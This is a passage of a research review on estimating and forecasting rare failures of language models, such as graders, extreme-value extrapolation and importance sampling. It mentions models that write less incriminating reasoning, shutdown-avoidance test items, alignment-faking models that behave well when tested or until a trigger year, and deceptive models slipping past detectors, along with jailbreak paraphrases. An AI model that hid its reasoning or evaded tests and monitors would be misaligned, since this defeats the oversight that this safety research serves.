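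Checking a forecast after release does not solve this problem. Williams and colleagues use the same graders before and after release, so a forecast can match the outcome because both include the same false alarms. At least some of their graders must be better than the one in the example. The self-harm grader flagged only 3.7 responses per 100,000, so its false-alarm rate can hardly be above 0.004%, but we still don't know how many of those flags were correct.

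The simplest remedy is for people to read the flagged responses. In the example, a sample of 700,000 responses would produce about 76 flags, of which around six would be real, and a person could read them all in a day. According to OpenAI's system card, severity level 4, for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, has only come up as a false alarm or in artificial tests of the monitor, so taking those flags at face value would have been badly misleading. Finding the failures that the grader missed is much harder, because they are hidden among hundreds of thousands of unflagged responses.

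Some graders also depend on the model's written reasoning. For example, a response counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew better. If a new model writes down less of what it is doing, the measured rate will fall even if the model is no more honest. This is a concern with Astra, because OpenAI found that its reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models.

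### Measurements from other companies

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, looked for a different kind of failure. It examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that the model could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a user's belief that they were being persecuted. According to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, the most common severe form, a distorted view of reality, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, and severe distortion of actions in one in 6,000. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

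Sharma and colleagues counted conversations with the potential for harm because a single transcript rarely shows what the user did next. They did find some users who had sent messages written by the model and later regretted it. The study covers only the consumer version of Claude, not products that businesses build with it, and can't detect harm that builds up over several conversations.

User ratings would not have revealed the problem, because users who gave feedback approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than average. Such conversations also seem to have become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the mix of people who chose to give feedback may have changed.

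The highest published rate comes from Meta, where a grader flagged 29.2% of about 43,000 real sessions in which developers used a coding agent (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Wink*). The agent failed to follow instructions in 15.95% of sessions, repeatedly failed to use tools correctly in 14.02%, made changes nobody had asked for in 6.62% and got stuck in loops in 5.21%. Most of these failures waste time but aren't dangerous, and a long session has many more chances to go wrong than a single chat response, so a rate 20 times ChatGPT's doesn't mean that coding agents are 20 times less safe.

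The graders were also less precise. Nanda and colleagues required at least 80% of flags to be correct. At exactly 80%, the grader for ignored instructions would wrongly flag about 3.2% of all sessions. That error rate is tolerable for a failure that occurs in one session in eight, but for one that occurs once in 100,000 sessions, it would make nearly every flag false.

Meta's sessions include work by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, so its data have the advantage that a company other than Anthropic measured how these models behaved in real use. The newer Opus 4.5 ignored instructions in fewer sessions than Sonnet 4.5 (13.19% compared with 18.69%) but got stuck in loops in more (3.59% compared with 2.18%). The figures cover only Meta's own developers, who work with internal tools and code that few other users of these models would see.

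## What can a small test say about a very large deployment?

If a developer tests a model on 1.3 million randomly chosen conversations and finds no failures of a certain kind, the model could still fail that way about 2,300 times in a billion conversations. Dorman and Gillman (2026) warn in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent once a model is in wide use. A developer can learn more by also measuring how close each test query came to causing a failure and extrapolating to larger numbers of queries. These forecasts are often useful, but they can be badly wrong if the test lacks the kinds of input that cause the worst failures.

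### Zero failures and the rule of three

Suppose that a model's true failure rate is r. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − r)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any r that would have produced such a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the highest r that survives satisfies

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) ≈ −3, and when r is small, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r. Therefore

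95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. With n = 1.3 million, the bound is 2.3 per million, or about 2,300 per billion. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. To lower the bound to one in a billion, a developer would need about three billion tests with no failures. A single failure among the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

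The rule assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles. The tests must also be independent. If 10,000 testers each send 130 near-copies of one prompt, the developer has 1.3 million results but little more information than 10,000 independent tests would give, and the bound could be as high as 3 in 10,000.

The rule of three also doesn't account for how close each passing query came to failing. A model that refuses a request may have had one chance in a thousand of complying, or one in a trillion. A test with many near-failures is more worrying than one with none.

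### Forecasting from near misses

Jones and colleagues use these near misses to forecast the results of many more queries. They first measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the test. They can do this by sampling many responses to each query and counting the harmful ones. If the harmful response is a particular sentence, they can instead multiply the probabilities of its tokens, which takes a single pass through the model and works even when p is far too small to estimate by sampling.

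They then convert each p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural ones. The score rises with p and has no upper limit, whereas p can never exceed 1.

Next they take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The survival probability of a score is the share of queries that score higher. In a test of 1,000 queries, it is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth highest. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to these ten points:

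log(survival probability) = a × score + b

The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. To forecast the score that one query in n will exceed, they set the survival probability to 1/n and solve for the score:

forecast score = −(log n + b)/a

Converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast for the worst of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three shapes. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the survival probability falls in a nearly straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues expect this shape partly by analogy with the scaling laws of AI training, in which a model's error falls predictably with more computation. The analogy is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that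 any particular model's scores will follow a straight line.

### An invented example

Suppose that a developer finds that the one-in-100 query has p = 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 query has p = 10⁻⁴. Two points are enough to draw a line, and extending it gives the last three rows of this table:

| Rarity of the query | p | −log p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.2 | −2.22 |
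| 1 in 10,000 | 0.22% | 6.1 | −1.81 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | 4.1 | −1.41 |
| 1 in a million | 6.5% | 2.7 | −1.00 |

Each time the query becomes ten times rarer, the score rises by 0.41 and −log p shrinks by a third. The forecast for the one-in-a-million query is therefore about 6.5%. Without the transformation, one might have assumed that p would keep growing a hundredfold per step, as it did in the first. That would give a probability of 100% for the one-in-100,000 query and an impossible 10,000% for the one-in-a-million query.

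The worst query accounts for only a small part of the total risk. If the line is right, a million queries will produce about 1.3 failures on average, and the chance of at least one is about 73%. Most of these failures come from queries between one in 1,000 and one in a million, because there are many more of them, though each is less dangerous than the worst query.

A conventional test of 1,000 queries, with one response to each, would almost certainly find no failures in this example. By the rule of three, the developer could then conclude only that there will be at most 3,000 failures per million queries. Extrapolating the line lowers this figure to about 1.3 per million, but only if the line stays straight well beyond the range of the test.

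The forecast is also sensitive to small errors. If the one-in-1,000 query had p = 3 × 10⁻⁵, the forecast for the one-in-a-million query would fall from 6.5% to 1.2%, and with p = 3 × 10⁻⁴ it would rise to 19%. A line fitted to ten points is steadier than one fitted to two, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which queries happen to be in the test.

### Tests on dangerous substances

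Jones and colleagues first tried the method on questions about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each, they generated 100,000 queries meant to draw out a piece of harmful information, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned only to be helpful. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries as the test and tried to forecast the results for much larger sets. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, each before and after safety training.

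They forecast worst-query risk, aggregate risk and *behaviour frequency*, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of one half, for example, the share of queries that are triggering inputs would be about one in 2.4 billion on the invented line above.

For comparison, Jones and colleagues also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the test scores, a method they call the log-normal baseline. It extrapolates from typical queries, whereas the line uses only the ten most dangerous ones. The table converts the average errors, which they measured on a logarithmic scale, into factors.

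| What they forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 times | 235 times |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Aggregate risk | 19 times | 330 times |

The line did much better than the baseline, but its forecasts were still wrong by a factor of 47 on average. About 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

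For safety, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because it gives false reassurance. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. The baseline did especially badly on behaviour frequency because even a moderate underestimate of the highest probabilities makes a query above the threshold look thousands of times rarer than it is.

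Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence or of its most informative word, which is quick to compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller, more realistic experiment, in which they sampled at least 100 full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether the answers contained the key word. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 when assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test. When every test query stayed below a probability of one half but some deployment query exceeded it, the forecasts correctly predicted this 75% of the time. This is probably the most encouraging result in the paper, although the larger sets contained at most 10,000 queries.

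Sampling this many answers takes a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could stop sampling early on queries that are clearly not among the worst, or use importance sampling, which draws likely failures more often and then corrects for the oversampling.

### Tests on misaligned choices

The method can also forecast failures that nobody is trying to cause, because some innocent system prompts may make a model behave worse than other prompts do. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and education. They combined these with 107 two-choice questions about whether the model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. In one question, the model had to choose between resisting and accepting a temporary shutdown for an update. The elicitation probability was the chance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked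 the misaligned answer.

The line's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The line's forecasts were too low 24% of the time, compared with roughly 90% for the baseline. But developers most need a forecast when no test prompt has produced a probability above one half, and there the line's advantage was much smaller, with an error of 0.14 compared with the baseline's 0.18. When Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well.

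Multiple-choice answers are weak evidence about behaviour. A model that chooses the answer accepting a shutdown might act differently as an agent with real tools. However, the experiment does show that the highest probabilities can follow a predictable pattern even when the inputs are not attacks.

### How far does the evidence reach?

In all these experiments, the simulated deployment was at most about 1,000 times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues had to measure the outcomes to check their forecasts, and measuring billions of queries would have cost too much. A developer with 1,000 test queries and a billion users' messages would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues say that this needs only slightly more extrapolation on their graph, because each tenfold increase takes up the same distance on a logarithmic axis. But the billion messages could still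 include kinds of input that the test never contained.

Angell and colleagues found that they could reliably estimate the chance that some unseen query would exceed a given level of risk, but they tested this over an even shorter range. They used 30% of their reworded harmful requests as the test and the other 70% as the deployment, so the deployment was only 2.3 times larger than the test. They split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request appeared in both sets in some form.

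Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to decide how to spend a red-teaming budget. A tester could generate either many queries with a cheap model or fewer with one that cost 10 to 100 times as much. The forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing whichever option was better more often. When the worst-query risks of the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. They tended to be slightly too high, and more so for longer extrapolations.

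### Why most forecasts are too high

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, trace this tendency to the way the method estimates how rare the test scores are. The method treats the highest score in a test of 1,000 as a one-in-1,000 score, but it might be a one-in-500 score in one test and a one-in-5,000 score in another. Averaging the survival probabilities would even out these differences, but the method fits a line to their logarithms, and the average of the logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average. On that scale, the highest test score is typically about 1.8 times rarer than the method assumes, while the tenth highest is only about 5% rarer. The method therefore overstates how quickly risk rises over the last stretch of the test, and the fitted line continues that rise into the deployment.

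The size of this effect depends on how many points the line uses and how much larger the deployment is than the test. With ten points and a perfectly straight tail, the forecast for a deployment 100 times the size of the test is too high, and would be about right for a deployment 4.6 times larger than that. For a deployment 1,000 times the size of the test, the factor is 9.6. If the line in the invented example had come from ten points, correcting for this would lower the forecast from 6.5% to roughly 1.7%. Other ways of estimating rarity can remove the average excess but not the random error in each forecast, because one small test will always differ from another.

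The tail may also curve. The forecast will be too high if the scores rise more slowly than the line as queries become rarer, for instance because they approach a maximum, and too low if they rise faster.

### How a missing group makes a forecast too low

The usual overestimate could fail as a safety margin when a developer needs it. Suppose one query in 100,000 belongs to an unusual group, such as requests in a language that safety training hardly covered, and the model fails on half of these. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of a million will contain about ten. The line describes only the ordinary queries, so its forecast for the worst query might be 6.5% or even one in a billion, when the true figure is 50%.

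The rule of three applies here too, so a group absent from 1,000 random queries could still make up 0.3% of the traffic, however well the line fits the other queries. Model B in the first section is an extreme case, because its failure probabilities on ordinary queries give no information about its secret string. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common inputs can predict the rare scores.

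Forecasts can also be too low for real messages. Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts from WildChat that its creators marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050, a deployment only eight times larger than the test, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. They chose this example to illustrate a large error, so it isn't typical.

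These results don't contradict those of Jones and colleagues, who generated all the queries for each substance by giving one model one set of instructions. Such queries probably resemble each other more than real users' messages do, so a small sample is less likely to miss an important group of queries.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the existing forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test, measure the error and adjust the model's weights to reduce it.

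A model can become more predictable by becoming worse, since a model that always fails is easy to forecast. In one trial without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore discarded the parts of each adjustment that would have made an individual score riskier in their main experiments.

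One test of the method used a password game, in which a small language model is told never to reveal a secret word and users try to extract it. Only 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training with the method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, making a typical error about eight times smaller. Training the model only to protect the password, or correcting the forecasts afterwards without changing the model, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. The method also lowered the worst leak probability about as much as direct safety training did.

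In the other main experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid without stepping on traps, which appeared in about 0.15% of the layouts. The new method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training to do the task well reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method did better only after Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected the forecasts from both, which raised the factors to 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

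The researchers built both tasks so that the original forecast would usually miss a rare group, so the results show that the method can fix a known problem under favourable conditions. Progress on real prompts was smaller. Their first attempts with the toxic WildChat prompts ruined the models' replies. A gentler version left the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, so a typical error was a little more than half its former size. The forecasts improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

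A model could also learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer. The password score measured only the first token of the reply, so the model might have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. The model leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none after training. By the rule of three, this still allows a leak rate of up to about one in 2,700. They trained no model with more than 8 billion parameters, and they tested only new inputs of the same kinds as those used in training.

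### When deployment inputs differ from test inputs

Both the rule of three and the line assume that the test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often represent future ones, so that developers can use earlier traffic or a small beta test. OpenAI replays real conversations for the same purpose. But people start using a new model for new tasks, and traffic changes over time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* notes that even without an attack, failures can become more common if a model learned the wrong goal in training and then encounters situations where that goal leads to bad behaviour.

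A change in the queries can be too small to notice and still make a forecast badly wrong. After Model B's secret string leaked, only two queries in a million contained it, but they caused almost all of the model's failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that however similar two distributions are by two standard measures, their worst cases can differ by any amount in a large enough deployment.

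In the password game, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when the test contained only the mildest kind of prompt and the deployment contained the other kinds. A typical forecast went from being wrong by a factor of about 60 to a factor of about 5,000. Training the model on the same mismatch fixed most of the problem, but it required examples of the deployment prompts, which a developer doesn't have for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

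Adaptive attackers cause the most trouble because they choose their queries based on the model's earlier answers. The simulated attackers in Jones and colleagues' experiments wrote every query without seeing the model's answers. In the invented example, such attackers would need over two million queries for a 95% chance of at least one failure. Suppose instead that an attacker finds the one-in-100,000 query, which has a 1.7% chance of success, and recognises from a half-helpful answer that it is promising. Sending it about 180 times gives the same 95% chance. The attacker can also reword it and keep the versions that work better, which may be far more dangerous than anything the line predicts for a million random queries.

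Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. This would help when an attack spreads gradually, because its early versions would appear among the highest scores before the attack became common. It would help much less against an attacker who develops a jailbreak on another model and succeeds on the first try.

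## How are probabilities too small for sampling estimated?

Researchers can estimate the probability of a very rare failure with importance sampling, which means sampling in a way that makes the failure more common, counting how often it occurs, and correcting for the change. Ordinary sampling needs about 100 failures to estimate a probability to within roughly 10%, so a failure with a probability of one in a billion would take around 100 billion samples. Importance sampling has cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 in tests on small open models. Estimating the probability of failures that nobody has found would be even more useful, but researchers have tried this only on tiny or untrained networks.

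A failure can be rare because the response is rare or because the input is rare. A model may respond harmfully to a certain request once in a million tries, or it may respond harmfully every time to one input in a million and never to the rest. The failure rate is one in a million in both cases. Researchers study rare responses by keeping the input fixed and sampling from a changed model, and they study rare inputs by keeping the model fixed and changing how they choose the inputs.

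### Importance sampling

Take one fixed input. Let P(y) be the probability that the original model gives the response y, and Q(y) the probability that a less safe version gives it. Let h(y) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Researchers draw k responses from the less safe version and calculate

estimated elicitation probability = (1/k) × sum over the k responses of h(y) × P(y)/Q(y)

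Each response y sampled from the less safe version is weighted by P(y)/Q(y), where P(y) is its probability under the original model and Q(y) is its probability under the less safe version. If the less safe version is 1,000 times more likely than the original to give a harmful response, that response counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the less safe version can produce every harmful response that the original can.

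Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and otherwise refuses, while the less safe version gives that answer half of the time. Among 1,000 responses from the less safe version, about 500 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. These weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of 0.0001, with a typical error of about 3%. Sampling from the original model would take ten million responses to be as accurate, and 1,000 of its responses would contain no harmful answer about 90% of the time.

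This example is unusually easy, because there is only one way to fail. Now suppose that there are two harmful answers, and that the less safe version rarely gives the one that is more common in the original:

| | Probability in the original | Probability in the less safe version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.00002 | 0.5 | 0.00004 |
| Answer B | 0.00008 | 0.0001 | 0.8 |

The true probability of harm is still 0.0001. But in about 90% of tests with 1,000 samples, answer B never appears and the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. If B appears once, the estimate jumps to about 0.00082, about eight times the true value. The estimates are correct only when averaged over many tests. The tests that give low estimates also look very reliable, because each contains about 500 harmful responses.

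The less safe version therefore has to fail often and in the same ways as the original. The ideal version would give only harmful responses, with the same relative frequencies as in the original, but sampling from it is generally infeasible.

### A less safe copy of the model

Angell and colleagues make their less safe versions of the model by activation steering. They find a direction in the model's internal activity linked to refusing and partly remove it. Stronger steering produces more harmful responses but also makes the steered version less like the original, so the weights vary more and the estimate becomes less accurate.

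Long responses add to this problem because the weight of a response is the product of one ratio for each token. If steering made every token in a 500-token response 1% more probable, the response's weight would fall to about 0.007. Angell and colleagues can reduce the effect by blending the two models' probabilities at each token. They can also have the steered copy generate only the first few tokens and the original generate the rest, which makes the ratio for every later token exactly 1. An automatic search tries different settings on 10% of the requests and chooses one combination for all the requests.

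They tested the method on the 313 plainly harmful requests described in the first section, comparing estimates from 1,000 weighted samples with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. Most estimates agreed closely. Across their tests, importance sampling matched the ordinary estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report that 500 weighted samples are enough to estimate a probability around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would miss such a failure 95% of the time.

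The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear once on average in 10,000 ordinary samples, and has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. Angell and colleagues left out requests with no failures in the ordinary samples, so they could not directly check estimates far below one in 10,000. They acknowledge that the ordinary estimates are less reliable at low probabilities.

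Estimates that take less compute are useful because a test with one response per request can rank models misleadingly. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer of the requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B. The order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request. After 10,000, Qwen had given at least one harmful response to 63.9% of the requests, and Llama to 74.0%. Someone worried about persistent attackers might therefore choose a different model from someone who expects each request only once.

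The method also works for failures that nobody is trying to cause. Angell and colleagues used 20 leading but harmless questions to measure how often two models flattered the user, and another 20 to measure how often they made up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and it helped more with flattery, the rarer failure.

### What paraphrases reveal

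In the first section's example, a plain paraphrase made a harmful answer from Phi-4 far more likely. Angell and colleagues found the same effect in three models for a request about spreading xenophobia. The table shows the estimated probability of a harmful answer.

| Model | Original wording | Most dangerous of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | about 1 in a million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 1 in 8 million | 28% |
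| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

Users who want the same thing will word their requests differently, so some of them may get a harmful answer on the first try even if the model almost never answers the request as worded in the test.

The high estimates are easier to trust than the low ones. Angell and colleagues sampled responses normally for the paraphrases with the highest estimates, and harmful responses did appear sooner. Normal sampling can't check a figure as small as the 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 in the first section, which may be too low if the steered copy missed some ways of failing. For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero. A language model gives every finite response some probability, so a zero from this method means only that the sample contained no response the judge called harmful. One paraphrase of the request raised the estimate to 14%.

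### Weights and judges

Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, both to steer the model and to calculate P(y). Developers have this access to their own models, but outsiders can use the method only on models with downloadable weights. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions might need only the model's token probabilities and the ability to write the start of its response.

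The method also needs a very reliable judge, because one false alarm can make an estimate far too high. In the example with a single harmful answer, the original model refuses 99.99% of the time and the less safe version 50% of the time, so a refusal has a weight of about 2. If the judge mistakes one refusal among the 1,000 responses for a harmful answer, the estimate rises by 0.002, which is 20 times the true probability. People could check the few flagged responses with the largest weights, since those affect the result most. But a judge can also miss harm that a capable model has disguised, and checking the flagged responses would not reveal this.

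Researchers have tried the method only on single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering. They could extend it to reasoning models by sampling the reasoning and the answer together, but reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, so the weights would probably vary much more. For longer conversations, they would also have to simulate users' replies.

### Searching for rare inputs

Wu and Hilton studied rare inputs that cause a model to output a single chosen token, which they used as a stand-in for a harmful response. Their models always took the most probable next token, so each input either caused the failure every time or never did. The failure rate was therefore the share of inputs that caused it.

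They tested models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbled English words. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each estimation method computation equivalent to 65,536 model runs. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would usually miss a token this rare.

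Two of the methods used importance sampling, which meant searching for inputs that produced the output token and weighting each one by how likely it was in the original distribution compared with the search. The simpler method made helpful tokens more common at each position in the input, without considering how tokens worked together. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk towards more promising inputs, so it could find combinations of tokens that worked together. Wu and Hilton adapted this walk from a known method for finding jailbreaks.

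Researchers can use a red-teaming method to estimate frequency in this way only if they can calculate the probability that the method would produce each input. They can do this for some automated searches, but not for a person inventing jailbreaks.

### Extrapolating from the model's activity

Wu and Hilton's other two methods estimated the probability without looking for failing inputs. The better one ran the model on many ordinary inputs and recorded its internal activity just before the output. It then split each record into two parts, combined every first part with every second part, and counted how many combinations would produce the token.

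Suppose a token appears only when both parts are unusually large. In a sample of 1,000 inputs, one part is large twice and the other three times, but never in the same input. The token is therefore absent from the sample, but pairing every value of one part with every value of the other gives a million combinations. Six of them would produce the token, so the estimate is six in a million. With 65,536 inputs, the method gets about 4.3 billion combinations without running the model again.

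This assumes that the two parts vary independently. The true probability is higher than the estimate if they tend to be large together, and lower if one is usually small when the other is large. Data in which the failure never occurs may give little indication of which is true.

Both search methods beat this extrapolation on average. The simpler search did better than the random walk on the smaller models but worse on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The remaining method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score. It was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

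To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, because many of the raw estimates were zero and their measure of error did not work for estimates of zero. They kept the comparison fair by holding out each token in turn when fitting the curve. A developer could not make this adjustment in practice, because it requires the true probabilities that the methods are meant to estimate.

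### Breaking a rare event into likelier steps

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu, takes a different approach to the same test, measuring how often each step towards the rare event happens rather than waiting for the whole event. The probabilities of the steps are then multiplied, so nine steps with a probability of one in ten give a probability of one in a billion.

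Each step uses a score, which is the chosen token's score in the model minus the best score of any other token. The token appears when the difference reaches zero. In a simplified version, the method would work as follows:

1. Start with 1,000 typical patterns of internal activity.
2. Keep the 100 with the highest scores and copy them until there are 1,000 again.
3. Change the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a copy below the score of the weakest survivor.
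4. Repeat until the scores reach zero, and multiply the shares that survived each round.

If this takes nine rounds and a tenth of the samples survive each one, the estimated probability is one in a billion. The method changes the model's internal activity rather than text because activity can move gradually towards a failure, while text changes by whole tokens.

To keep the changes realistic, Parulekar and Liu fitted a probability distribution to the activity that real inputs produced. The result depends heavily on the distribution's tail. When they used a bell curve instead of a distribution that allows more extreme values, the median error score in their tuning runs was five times higher. The method can also count a failure that can't happen, because it can reach a pattern of activity that no text would produce.

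Splitting can also bias estimates in other settings. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) examined a method that estimates an AI agent's chance of completing a task by dividing the task into subtasks. The method's estimates varied less than those from ordinary sampling, but they were biased.

### Which errors matter more?

The best method in Parulekar and Liu's tests depended on how they scored the errors. Their scoring rule remains finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. If r is the true probability and s the estimate, then

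penalty = integral from r to s of (t − r)/(t + ε)^α dt

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite at zero. The number α sets the balance between the two kinds of error. Parulekar and Liu also multiply the penalty by r^(α − 2), so that an estimate ten times too low costs about the same whether the true probability is one in a million or one in a billion. Ignoring the tiny effect of ε, the penalties are:

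| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 |
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 |

With α = 1.5, the penalty is the same for estimates that are too low or too high by the same factor. With α = 2, the penalty for an estimate 100 times too low is 26 times the penalty for one 100 times too high. Setting α = 2 and leaving out ε gives the measure that Wu and Hilton used.

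When overestimates and underestimates carried equal penalties, the splitting method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Wu and Hilton's extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates carried a larger penalty, the extrapolation did better than splitting because it usually overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens, and the penalty for this was small. The search methods often found no failing input for the rarest tokens, so their estimates were zero.

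A developer checking for a catastrophic failure may reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate the risk. But if the method overestimates every rare risk, investigators could spend time on failures that hardly ever happen.

All of these estimates were rough, with errors that typically varied between tokens by a factor of about 4 to more than 1,000, depending on the method and model. The true values were uncertain too, because even 4.3 billion runs produce a one-in-a-billion token only about four times, which gives a typical error of 48%. That error is too small to explain the differences between the methods, but splitting's advantage was mainly among the rarest tokens, where the true values are least certain.

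### Can training count failures that nobody has found?

Developers could also use such an estimate to make a model safer. The usual way to remove rare failures is adversarial training, in which testers search for inputs that cause a failure and the developer trains the model on them. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that this may not be enough, because users can come across failure-causing inputs that the testers missed, and attackers can search harder than the testers did. A model might also behave well whenever it detects signs of training. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

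The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, proposes training the model to lower its estimated probability of failure. Testers would describe a broad distribution of inputs instead of finding particular ones. If the estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights, training can reduce it like any other measure of error.

Wu and Hilton point out that training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training. The estimate is based on the failing inputs that the search finds, so if it finds none, the estimate is zero and training has nothing to reduce. An estimate based on the model's internal activity can be above zero even when no search has found a failing input, so lowering it could reduce failures that adversarial training would miss.

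The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if 20 internal features are active at once. If each is active on one input in 100, and they are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Random sampling would in practice never find such an input, but the calculation uses only the rate at which each feature is active on ordinary inputs.

This number depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the 20 features were always active together, the probability would be one in 100. Data about each feature separately can't show whether the features are independent or always active together, so the method would have to use the model or the inputs to determine how they are related.

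The argument is strongest for a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Such a model might recognise tests almost perfectly but still mistake one test in a trillion for a real opportunity. A well-behaved model would be far less likely to take a complicated harmful action by accident. Even an inaccurate estimate could distinguish the two models if it showed that one of them would sometimes cause harm deliberately.

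But this requires a grader (the Alignment Research Center calls it a "catastrophe detector") that makes even fewer mistakes than the model. Otherwise, its false alarms will hide the real failures. A deceptive model could also choose actions that the grader will miss. The Alignment Research Center says it does not yet know how to build a suitable grader.

The distribution must also give the dangerous inputs enough probability. If the dangerous input is the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number, as in the third section, testers can include every number of the right length in the distribution. But the correct factors would then be so improbable that training against the estimate would hardly change how the model responds to them. The Alignment Research Center accepts that its current ideas would not catch every case like this.

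### How far have these methods got?

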